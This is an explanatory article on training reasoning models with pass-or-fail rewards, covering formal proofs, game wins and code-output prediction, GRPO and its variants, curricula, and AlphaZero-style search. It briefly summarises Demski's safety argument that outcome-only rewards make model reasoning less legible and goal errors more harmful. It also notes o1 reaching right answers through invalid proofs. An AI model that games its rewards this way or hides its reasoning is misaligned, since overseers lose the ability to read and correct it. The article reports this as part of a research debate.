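# Training reasoning models on formal proofs, game wins and code-output prediction: how each works and where it may stall

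## The three proposed training tasks and the forecasts about them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a computer program automatically judge whether each piece of the model's work succeeded. AI companies use it to make reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known one. Two months later, people on LessWrong, a forum where AI and its risks are debated, discussed three further tasks that might suit this kind of training: writing complete formal proofs, winning text-based video games and predicting what a piece of code will output. In that discussion and others over the following months, people also forecast that such training would be too slow, would run out of problems, or would improve models only at the tasks they trained on.

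### Basic terms

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. It generates sentences by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The model learns these probabilities by training on a very large body of existing text, where the correct next token is always known. Researchers call the model at this stage, before any reinforcement learning, the base model.

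A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Writing out the steps helps because the model takes its own output as input, so each step can build on the earlier ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, meaning one complete try from the prompt to the final answer. The attempt earns a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown good attempts, but someone or something has to score the ones it makes, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used to turn base models into chatbots, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its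 predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a verifier, such as a proof checker, game engine or code interpreter. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a function that should return Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the function on a few inputs with known outputs (the tenth number should be 55) and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

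A reward that depends only on the final result is an outcome reward. A process reward scores individual steps along the way.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think when answering. The company showed users summaries of the chains of thought but hid the raw versions. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the source of the reward.

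In *The problem with reasoners* (November 2024), Aidan McLaughlin, a writer on AI who joined OpenAI about two months later, reported that OpenAI admitted to training o1 on domains with easy verification and hoped that the skill would generalize. McLaughlin added that nobody outside the company knew for sure how the training worked. Some readers inferred that o1 had learned from process rewards. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who posts as gwern, disagreed in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the method behind its own reasoning model, R1. Branwen took that work and the public remarks of OpenAI staff as evidence that scoring individual tokens did not work, at least for the time being, and that developers had to let the model ramble and keep the attempts that ended in a correct answer. The only figure on scale comes from a livestream in which OpenAI staff said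 that o3, o1's successor, used ten times as much training compute as o1, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

### The exchange of November 2024

The three tasks come from the comments under Abram Demski's post *o1 is a bad idea* (November 2024). The post itself is about safety. It argues that training a model by rewarding any text that leads to right answers makes its reasoning harder to read and makes mistakes in specifying its goals more harmful.

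Noosphere89, a pseudonymous commenter whose side of the argument is recorded in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, was one of the people who disagreed. Noosphere89 thought that reinforcement learning on sparse feedback would "almost certainly be super-uncompetitive" with every other approach until well after AI had automated all research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Sparse feedback provides little training signal per unit of text or time.

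Demski answered with three examples, which he called speculative. Something like Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on the branches that have looked best so far, could help train models on very difficult mathematics, with reward only for complete formal proofs. Models could also play text-based video games, with reward for winning, or reason in a chain of thought about code, with reward for predicting its output. He asked whether Noosphere89 thought that these things "just won't work well enough to be relevant".

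Noosphere89 replied yes, assuming goals that play out over 1 to 10 years, "or maybe even just 1 year timescales", with no reward shaping and no feedback on intermediate steps. A system that learned from such goals would need far too much training time, and plausibly far too much compute, depending on how sparse the feedback was. By then, AIs trained on denser feedback would "already rule the world".

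Demski replied that he had not meant anything nearly that sparse. He had understood the contrast as running from RLHF, at the very dense end, to chess, at the very sparse end, and he still thought o1 was a move towards chess.

So the two were using "sparse" for very different frequencies of feedback. A model training on existing text gets a correction at every token. In RLHF, it gets a score for each answer, often after a few hundred tokens. A chess program that learns only from results gets one score per game, after perhaps eighty moves counting both sides. Noosphere89's hypothetical system gets at most one a year. The difference matters because a model that learns from its own attempts can't improve until it gets their results. A year has room for about 52,000 successive rounds of learning if each attempt and its check take ten minutes, but only one if an attempt takes a year, even with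 thousands of copies running in parallel.

The objection about years mostly doesn't apply to Demski's three tasks, because proof checkers, game engines and interpreters usually return a verdict within seconds or minutes of a completed attempt. Feedback is least sparse for predicting code output, since a short program may need only a page of reasoning, and probably most sparse for a long text adventure. The remark about compute applies more, because feedback is also sparse when verdicts come quickly but nearly all are failures. Chess largely avoids this problem because when a program plays against copies of itself, every decisive game has a winner to learn from. But a model attempting a theorem far beyond its ability can fail ten thousand times in a row and learn nothing about what a success would look like.

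### Other forecasts

Several people made more specific predictions around the same time, mostly about o1-style training in general and mathematics in particular.

1. Gwern Branwen, early 2025: if developers demand fully valid proofs in Lean (a programming language and proof checker for mathematics) from the outset, no attempt will succeed and training will go nowhere.
2. Gwern Branwen, January 2025: a checker can certify that a proof is valid, but no checker can say whether the theorem was worth proving.
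3. LGS, a pseudonymous commenter, early 2025: people must supply the problems and the answers, and this caps the skill a model can reach.
4. Aidan McLaughlin, November 2024, and Gwern Branwen, January 2025: gains in mathematics and coding will not transfer to other work.
5. Gwern Branwen, January 2025, and a commenter who replied to him: progress will stall where checking is expensive.

Branwen's forecast about Lean counts against requiring the chain of thought to be a formal proof, but much less against rewarding finished proofs. It comes from a thread that *All of LGS's Comments + Replies* preserves in part. LGS argued there that formal proofs could have played no role in training o1 or o3, because both models made so many formally incorrect arguments. On problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, o1 had reached the right answer by a wrong proof on nearly every question. This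 evidence is only suggestive, since practice in Lean may not improve the proofs a model writes in English. Branwen answered that developers could not be so strict early on. Out of 1,000 attempts they might get one useful transcript, and requiring the transcript itself to be a valid Lean proof would leave them with none. He proposed letting the model solve problems any way it can, then returning to the easiest ones with stricter criteria. Alternatively, he suggested prompting for a proof in Lean and scoring whether the final answer validates. That option is close to what Demski had described, with free-form thinking first and a checker at the end, but the model would still have to produce a first valid proof before there was any success to reward.

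LGS's own worry was where the feedback would come from. Chess and Go end in a win or a loss, but if a program generates the question of how many distinct solutions x³ + y³ + xyz = 0 has modulo 17¹⁷, it is unclear how anyone would know the right answer in order to reward it. LGS guessed that companies were paying people to write high-quality questions and answers, and asked to be corrected if this was wrong. If the guess was right, models could not improve without limit as game-playing programs had. If the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, is a thousand times harder than anything people can annotate, this kind of training would never produce a model that could solve it.

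A commenter called wassname pointed to rStar-Math, a system that builds a tree of possible solutions and uses a model to estimate which steps lead to correct answers. LGS had already objected that training on a model's judgement cannot take the model beyond what it already knows without outside feedback. That seems right, and for formal proofs Lean provides that feedback. It can check a proof of LGS's own example, the claim that every integer is a sum of at most 1,000 eleventh powers, without an answer key. Training is therefore limited by the supply of theorems rather than answers, since someone still has to provide theorems of suitable difficulty in a form that Lean accepts.

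Another commenter, Petropolitan, expected that part to be easy in 2025 because models already translated well between programming languages. Two months later, Petropolitan tried to turn an AI-written solution of a difficult integral into Lean, but couldn't get Lean's mathematics library running. Petropolitan conceded the point but predicted that the Google researchers behind AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry proofs, would probably solve the problem in a year or two.

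Someone replied to Branwen's complaint about worthless theorems by saying that even ugly tautologies are interesting, and are useful training data for learning to prove things. This is a fair answer if the aim is skill at proving, but it doesn't provide a way to reward a model for choosing a good question.

McLaughlin was blunter than Branwen about transfer, writing that reasoners like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". His evidence was that o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, at six times the cost. Two writing tasks and one preview model are weak evidence for such a general claim. When he raised the issue with OpenAI's reasoning team, they agreed it was a problem and said more reinforcement learning would fix it. Branwen did not expect brilliance at coding to make a model a genius at booking plane tickets,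 but he also gave the best counterargument. Systems trained on a narrow range of tasks sometimes break at the slightest change, then suddenly generalize once the training data becomes varied enough. He also allowed that mastering only mathematics and coding would be a massive advance.

Those who expect a stall compare this training with that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero had a simulator that it could not cheat, and most human work has no such simulator. The commenter who replied agreed about domains where checking is expensive but thought that most tasks of interest are easier to verify than to solve, with mathematics and code close to ideal. Petropolitan gave the hard case of a biology laboratory, which has little use for hundreds of cheap AI predictions a day if it needs months, and much more money, to test them. Epoch AI's *The promise of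 reasoning models* (2025) makes an optimistic forecast from the same premise. Its central claim is that such training will produce AIs that are narrowly superhuman at abstract tasks whose correct answers are easy to check.

Results on all three of Demski's tasks are easy to check, so the predicted stall concerns how far the method can extend to other tasks. Nobody in these threads made a separate forecast for text games or code output. The limits researchers expect on those two tasks come from later technical work.

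## How a model learns from a single pass-or-fail reward

With an outcome reward, the training program gets one number for a whole attempt and must use it to update a model with billions of parameters. Most current systems do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants, according to *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026). GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

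### One training step

For a single problem, a step goes like this.

1. The model makes a group of attempts, say 16. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program works out an advantage for each attempt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
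4. The program adjusts the model's parameters. Every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable in the place where it occurred, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The larger the advantage, the larger the change.

An attempt moves the model most when its result is rare in its group. If exactly one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ −0.26. The advantages in a group always add to zero. With eight successes, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. With fifteen successes, each success gets about +0.26 and the one failure gets about −3.87.

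The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The program computes the gradient of that sum, which is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. It multiplies the gradient by the attempt's advantage and averages the results over the group. GRPO also limits how far the model changes. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion (say 20%) from its value at the time of the attempt, that token no longer contributes to updates that would move it further in the same direction. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict the model's reward and compared each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

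Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake in line 3, notices it in line 10 and ends with the right answer, GRPO makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. If an attempt with nine good steps and one bad one fails, all ten steps become less likely. The method works only because these effects average out over thousands of attempts. A habit that has nothing to do with success turns up in good and bad attempts alike, so its effects roughly cancel, while a helpful habit turns up more often in the good ones. Averaging helps less when few attempts succeed.

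The program repeats these steps many times. Developers who train a model to imitate written answers usually go through the answers once or twice, while RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, according to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The standard example of training on outcomes alone is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025 alongside R1. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training the model to imitate written solutions. The reward came from fixed rules that compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran tests on code. The rules also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but they did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American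 high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final 71.0%. A model that already gets some competition problems right will produce groups with both successes and failures from the start of training. Lambert notes that several sources found this kind of training viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before outcome rewards can improve it.

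### When every attempt fails

The model learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. If all 16 fail, the mean reward is 0 and every attempt's reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 succeed, because every reward again equals the mean.

Let p be the probability that one attempt by the current model at this problem succeeds. A group of G attempts contains only successes with probability pᴳ and only failures with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so it is mixed, containing both, with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts, a mixed group is almost certain at p = 0.5, but the chance falls to about 15% at p = 0.01 and 1.6% at p = 0.001. A problem with p = 0.001 therefore takes about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to produce one mixed group. If each attempt runs to 8,000 tokens, the model writes 8 million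 tokens for one useful comparison. At p = 0.99, the chance of a mixed group is again about 15%, so training also slows down on problems the model has nearly mastered.

Some training methods, including DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discard groups whose attempts all passed or all failed and keep drawing problems until they have a full batch of mixed groups. The model still spends time writing the discarded attempts, and writing attempts is usually the slowest part of training.

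Low success rates are normal for long problems. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task of n steps, such as a proof, in which every step has to be right. If the model gets each step right with probability q, it completes the task with probability qⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts. At 95%, it does so about once in 13. Length therefore greatly reduces a mediocre model's success rate, but a modest gain in reliability makes long problems much more learnable, and some of the remedies below depend on this.

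### How much one result can teach

Information theory limits how much information a pass-or-fail result can provide. To someone who already knows the probability of passing, p, one result provides on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, called the binary entropy of p.

| Success rate p | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Information in one result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1 bit |
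| 0.1 | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.081 bits |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.011 bits |

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt is 8,000 tokens long. If the model's chance of passing is 0.001, the average is 0.011 bits, or about 1.4 bits per million tokens of reasoning. A written solution of the same length would supply a correct next token at each of 8,000 positions. Many of those tokens would be easy to guess, which narrows the gap in information, but it is still very large. Longer attempts widen it, since each one uses more compute and still returns at most one bit.

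When successes are rare, each one carries far more information than the average attempt. At p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits, while a failure carries only 0.0014 because it was nearly certain. Most of what the model can learn therefore comes from successes, so getting the first few and using them well matters far more than collecting more failures.

### Successes already present in the base model

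Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, worked out how rare the first successes can be for a task simple enough to allow proofs. The model sees a string of bits and has to give its parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Its training text contains short examples, which give the bits and then the answer, and long examples, which write out the running parity after every bit before the answer. A neural network learns the long method easily, but learning to give the answer directly for a string of 50 bits takes an impractical number of examples.

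Long examples made up a quarter of the text. After about 10 million examples, when the model always chose the most probable token, it still did no better than chance. When it sampled tokens instead, it used the long method a quarter of the time and was right every time it did. Otherwise it guessed, and half of those guesses were right.

Outcome reward then raises the share of long answers with each round. Out of 100 attempts, 25 are long and correct and about 37 are short and correct by luck. If the model trains only on those, long answers make up 40% of what it writes next, then 57% after a second round and 73% after a third. Tsilivis and colleagues found that, under the most-probable-token rule, the model switched to long answers once their share passed about a third. This explains why accuracy in their experiments jumped from chance to 100% almost as soon as reinforcement learning began.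 They proved, for a simplified model, that the two stages together succeed as long as the share of long examples is not exponentially small in the number of bits. The number of reinforcement rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against a long answer.

By this result, a share of one in a thousand needs only a few more rounds than one in ten. The result assumes that the training text already contains correct and elaborate demonstrations, however rare. Tsilivis and colleagues argue that this is a natural assumption about internet-scale text, even for the hardest tasks. It is more plausible for school mathematics than for a long text adventure or a new theorem in Lean, where existing text may contain nothing close to the winning moves or the proof. Timing also matters, because when Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early in the first stage, answers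 grew longer but the model sometimes never learned the task.

### Giving rare successes more weight

The remedies that need the least extra computation keep the same problems and change how the training program uses successful attempts. They address a weakness of small groups, which can miss unusual methods that work. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, nearly all by a common method, and 1% of all attempts succeed by an unusual one. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group will be mixed, and so change the model, without including the unusual method. In this example, it is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often change nothing and very large ones usually include the unusual method, so the damage is greatest at intermediate sizes, which are the ones most developers have enough computing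 power to use.

Probabilities have to add up to one, so when the update makes the common method more likely, something else has to become less likely. That can be the unusual method, even though it was correct. In a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct action rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions.

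F-GRPO, a method from Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and γ is a setting that the developer chooses. With γ = 1, a group with one success in 16 attempts keeps 94% of its effect, while a group with fifteen successes keeps 6%. The method therefore weakens updates on problems that the model already solves most of the time, rather than strengthening rare successes. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with 8 attempts per problem, F-GRPO raised the average pass@256 (the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) on mathematics tests from 64.1% to 70.3%. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved. With 8 attempts per problem, F-GRPO matched the pass@256 that ordinary GRPO reached with 32.

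Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change the goal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate p, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 on a hard problem counts for as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.51. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximize the average of log p, as training on existing text does for correct tokens. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so hard problems count for more. They also show that

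log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximizing log p therefore amounts to improving pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the pass@1 term.

MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For one success in 16, the advantages become +15 and −1, where GRPO gives +3.87 and −0.26. A fuller version of the paper, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares the methods by the weight each gives a problem's gradient, which depends only on p. With very large groups, a problem at p = 0.01 has a weight of 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning, about 10 in GRPO and 100 in MaxRL. At p = 0.5 the weights are 1, 2 and 2. With groups of 16, however, MaxRL's weight at p =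 0.01 works out to only about 14, because most groups contain no successes.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An untrained network that guesses one category starts at about p = 0.001. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no real progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL with enough guesses came close to standard supervised training. They then trained a small model on a million computer-generated mazes, where MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO with 128. They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four tests. To solve the same share of problems, a model trained with GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as one trained with MaxRL, provided a perfect verifier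 picked out the correct attempts.

Those are large gains for one line of code, but neither method helps with a problem that the model never solves. F-GRPO multiplies advantages that are already zero. MaxRL would divide by zero, so the formula in *RL2ML* (2026), which builds on MaxRL, sets the update to zero when there are no successes. Before training on the mazes, Tajwar and colleagues gave their model a short period of supervised training so that it would solve some of them. MaxRL also gives a single success a lot of weight, so the updates are noisy when successes are few, and an attempt that reached the right answer by luck counts as much as a sound one. In its present form, MaxRL needs pass-or-fail rewards and fresh attempts from the current model.

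### Mixing easy and hard problems

If reweighting can't create the first success on a hard problem, practice on easier problems might. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of when it does. (A curriculum is an ordering of training problems by difficulty. Theirs is implicit because nobody sets the order.)

Huang and colleagues study a task in which a model follows a list of instructions. The model starts in some state, applies L instructions in order and receives a reward if the final state is right. It can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly, but it has to learn which instruction to look up at each step. Huang and colleagues prove that the model learns this from outcome reward when the list is short. Beyond a critical length, an untrained model does no better than guessing, and the gradient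 is exponentially small in L. Supervised training, which corrects the model after every step, does not have this problem with long lists.

Let Δ be the model's margin at each step, roughly how much more probable the right next state is than an unrelated one. The learning signal from problems with L steps is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). This is close to zero for long problems while Δ is small, and for all problems once Δ is close to 1, because the model has little left to learn. If Δ were 0.8 at every length (it is actually lower on longer problems), Δᴸ(1 − Δ) would be about 0.066 for 5 steps, 0.007 for 15 steps and 0.000009 for 45 steps. At this stage the model learns from the 5-step problems, and what it learns raises Δ for the longer ones too.

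Whether training stalls depends on how much longer the problems get from one difficulty level to the next. If each level's problems are only a few times longer than the last, the longer ones begin to give a training signal while the model is still learning from the shorter ones, and it improves steadily. If the next level's problems are much longer, they give no signal until the model is nearly perfect on the short ones, which by then have almost stopped changing it. In that case, the theory predicts a long period with no visible progress, followed by a sudden jump.

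The experiments mostly fit this account. In a small simulation of the task, a model trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 instructions learned the lengths in order, shortest first. A model trained on lists of 5 and 35 stayed near zero on the longer lists throughout. Huang and colleagues then trained real language models on multiplication, with a reward only for the exact product, groups of 8 attempts and 1,000 training steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from 4, 5 or 6 digits alone, so the difficulty at which learning fails depends heavily on the model.

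In mixed training, the smaller model was given either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9, and the larger model either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. With small gaps, the success rate on each length rose soon after the rate on the next shorter one. With large gaps, the success rate on the middle length stayed flat for a long time before rising, and the rate on the longest stayed at zero until the end of training. The long plateau matches the prediction, but the predicted jump on the longest problems did not appear, so we can't tell from these runs whether learning was greatly delayed or would never have happened.

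A smooth mixture therefore needs problems at every level of difficulty between what the model can do and what the developer wants it to do, and a verifier doesn't supply them. Developers can make such a range of multiplication problems by adding digits, but famous conjectures don't come with a similar range of easier problems. Huang and colleagues also vary only the length of a problem. They point out that hard problems may call for unusual skills that easy ones never exercise, and that their theory doesn't cover planning or search. If a proof depends on a construction that appears in no easier problem, practice on shorter proofs doesn't guarantee that the model will find it.

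### Problem generators that adjust their difficulty

A program that writes problems can fill the gaps between difficulty levels and raise the difficulty as the model improves. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such programs by hand for *RLVE*. Each generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind, checks the answers and has a difficulty setting that starts at 0. In the sorting program, a higher setting means a longer list of numbers.

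Training starts with the easiest problems. Once the model has made enough attempts at the current top level, the program checks its accuracy there. If accuracy is at least 90%, the program raises the top level by one. It later drops the lowest levels, so the model always practises on a narrow range of levels near the limit of its ability.

Many of the generators rely on checking being easier than solving. One differentiates a function and gives the model the result to integrate. Another fills in a Sudoku grid, blanks out some cells and checks the model's answer against the rules. Many others come from programming contests, but the model has to work out the output without running a program, while the checker runs one. This is close to Demski's proposal about code.

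To test whether adjusting the difficulty helps, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and on multiplication, with adaptive difficulty and with three fixed ranges. With the range 0 to 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, because the model had mastered every problem in that range. With wide ranges, training continued but far fewer groups were mixed. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of mixed groups highest and did as well as or better than a fixed range chosen to match the test. They also trained four models on 256 generators at once. After 400 steps, the top level ranged from 0 to 12 across generators, which shows why a single fixed range suits few of them. All four models did worse when trained with a fixed range of 0 to 20 on every generator, even though that range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached.

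The best-known result with these generators started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 H100 hours, which had stopped improving on its 136,000 problems. Training it for about 1,100 more H100 hours with all 400 generators raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on the old problems raised it by 0.49. Adaptive difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the generators also supplied new kinds of problem. The result shows that a model that has run out of useful problems can still learn from new ones.

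It takes skilled labour to design each generator so that harder problems contain the easier ones, and to write a checker that handles every form an answer might take. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models build the generators automatically, but found that quality was hard to maintain without human help. They leave creative writing and open-ended research for future work, because no program can define the reward. A generator also has no difficulty level below 0, so if a model fails all of the easiest problems, the difficulty never changes and every attempt in a group again receives a reward of zero.

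### Revealing part of a solution

If there is no series of easier problems to train on, a developer can make one from a single hard problem by showing the model most of the answer. Suppose again that a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. If the model is shown all but the last step of a correct solution, it succeeds with probability q instead of qⁿ. Each time it learns to finish reliably, the developer shows it one step fewer. Amani and colleagues describe this as replacing one hopeless search with n easy ones.

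Real solutions don't divide neatly into steps, and some problems need more help than others. The AdaBack method therefore adjusts how much of the written solution to reveal for each problem. It keeps a range of possible shares for each one, at first 0 to 100%, and picks a share at random from that range. If it picks 60%, the model sees the first 60% of the solution's tokens and makes a group of attempts to complete the rest. If the average reward falls below a threshold, the next share comes from between 60% and the top of the range. Otherwise, it comes from between 0 and 60%. The model also occasionally gets problems with none of the solution revealed, since it will have to work that way after training.

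Amani and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can work where other training fails. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must equal the parity of that bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random answer in the right format is correct once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, 1,024 solved examples. When the model imitated the examples and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it earned only the 0.1 reward for correct format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that cuts solutions into pieces and trains on all of them together, reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

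The gains on ordinary mathematics are smaller. Amani and colleagues report these test accuracies, in percent, for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school word problems. Its base-7 version writes all numbers in base 7, and its paired version joins two problems into one. MATH contains competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 3B | Base-7 GSM8K, 3B | Paired GSM8K, 3B |
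|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9 | 63.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 72.7 | 17.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack only | 39.2 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 19.9 | 49.9 | 42.2 |

The biggest difference by far is between reinforcement learning alone and the methods that also use written solutions. On the paired problems, the 3B model learned nothing from outcomes alone and reached 42.7% when it first imitated the solutions. AdaBack, which reveals the solutions gradually, usually scores a few points higher than imitating them first, and sometimes a few points lower. So most of the benefit here comes from having the solutions. R3 did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, where line breaks mark the steps cleanly, and mostly worse on harder collections, where they don't.

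AdaBack gave no gain when the problems were easy for the model. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct solved nearly all of the MATH training problems within a few hundred iterations with or without it. In a very large collection, the model sees each problem too rarely for AdaBack to find the right amount of help for that problem, so AdaBack has to use an average over all problems instead.

A model can partly succeed at a formal proof without a complete solution to copy from. Tree search tries many continuations from a promising partial proof, and a developer can split a theorem into lemmas that a checker accepts one at a time. AdaBack needs a full written solution for every training problem, so it has nothing to reveal for a theorem that nobody has proved, which is the limit that LGS described.

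## Tree search during training

Demski's proposal for mathematics relied on something like Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to find rare successes. It follows the example of AlphaZero, which used search to generate training data for board games. Attempts to do the same with text have had mixed results.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value. The value predicts the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started the network with random parameters and trained it in a loop.

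1. From the current position, the program runs many simulations. Each one moves down the tree of positions explored so far, taking the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches a new position.
2. The network evaluates the new position. The program adds it to the tree and includes its value in the running average for every move on the path that led there.
3. After the simulations, the program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. It plays both sides of the game this way.
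4. When the game ends, the network trains on every position in it. Its move probabilities shift towards the shares of simulations that the search gave each move, and its value shifts towards the actual result.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The score in step 1 balances moves that have done well against moves that the search has barely tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for steps of reasoning, which for a move a is

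score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P(a) is the probability the network gives it. N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search tries a move with high P(a) early but keeps returning to it only if its results are good.

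Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose every simulation through A returns 0.1, through B 0.5 and through C −0.2. Let c be 1 and Q be 0 for untried moves, and count the first evaluation of the position as one visit.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
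| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.28 | A |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |

The network starts with probabilities of 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A four times, B twelve times and C never, so the network's training target is now 25%, 75% and 0%. The network learns to prefer B without a search, and the next search starts from these better probabilities.

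For one position, the training loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + a penalty on large parameters,

where z is the result of the game, v is the predicted value and π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but AlphaZero gets a separate target for every move of the game. These targets are only as good as the value estimates behind them, which the results of finished games gradually correct.

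Most of the computation goes into playing games. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program at the time, after four hours of training.

### Moves made of text

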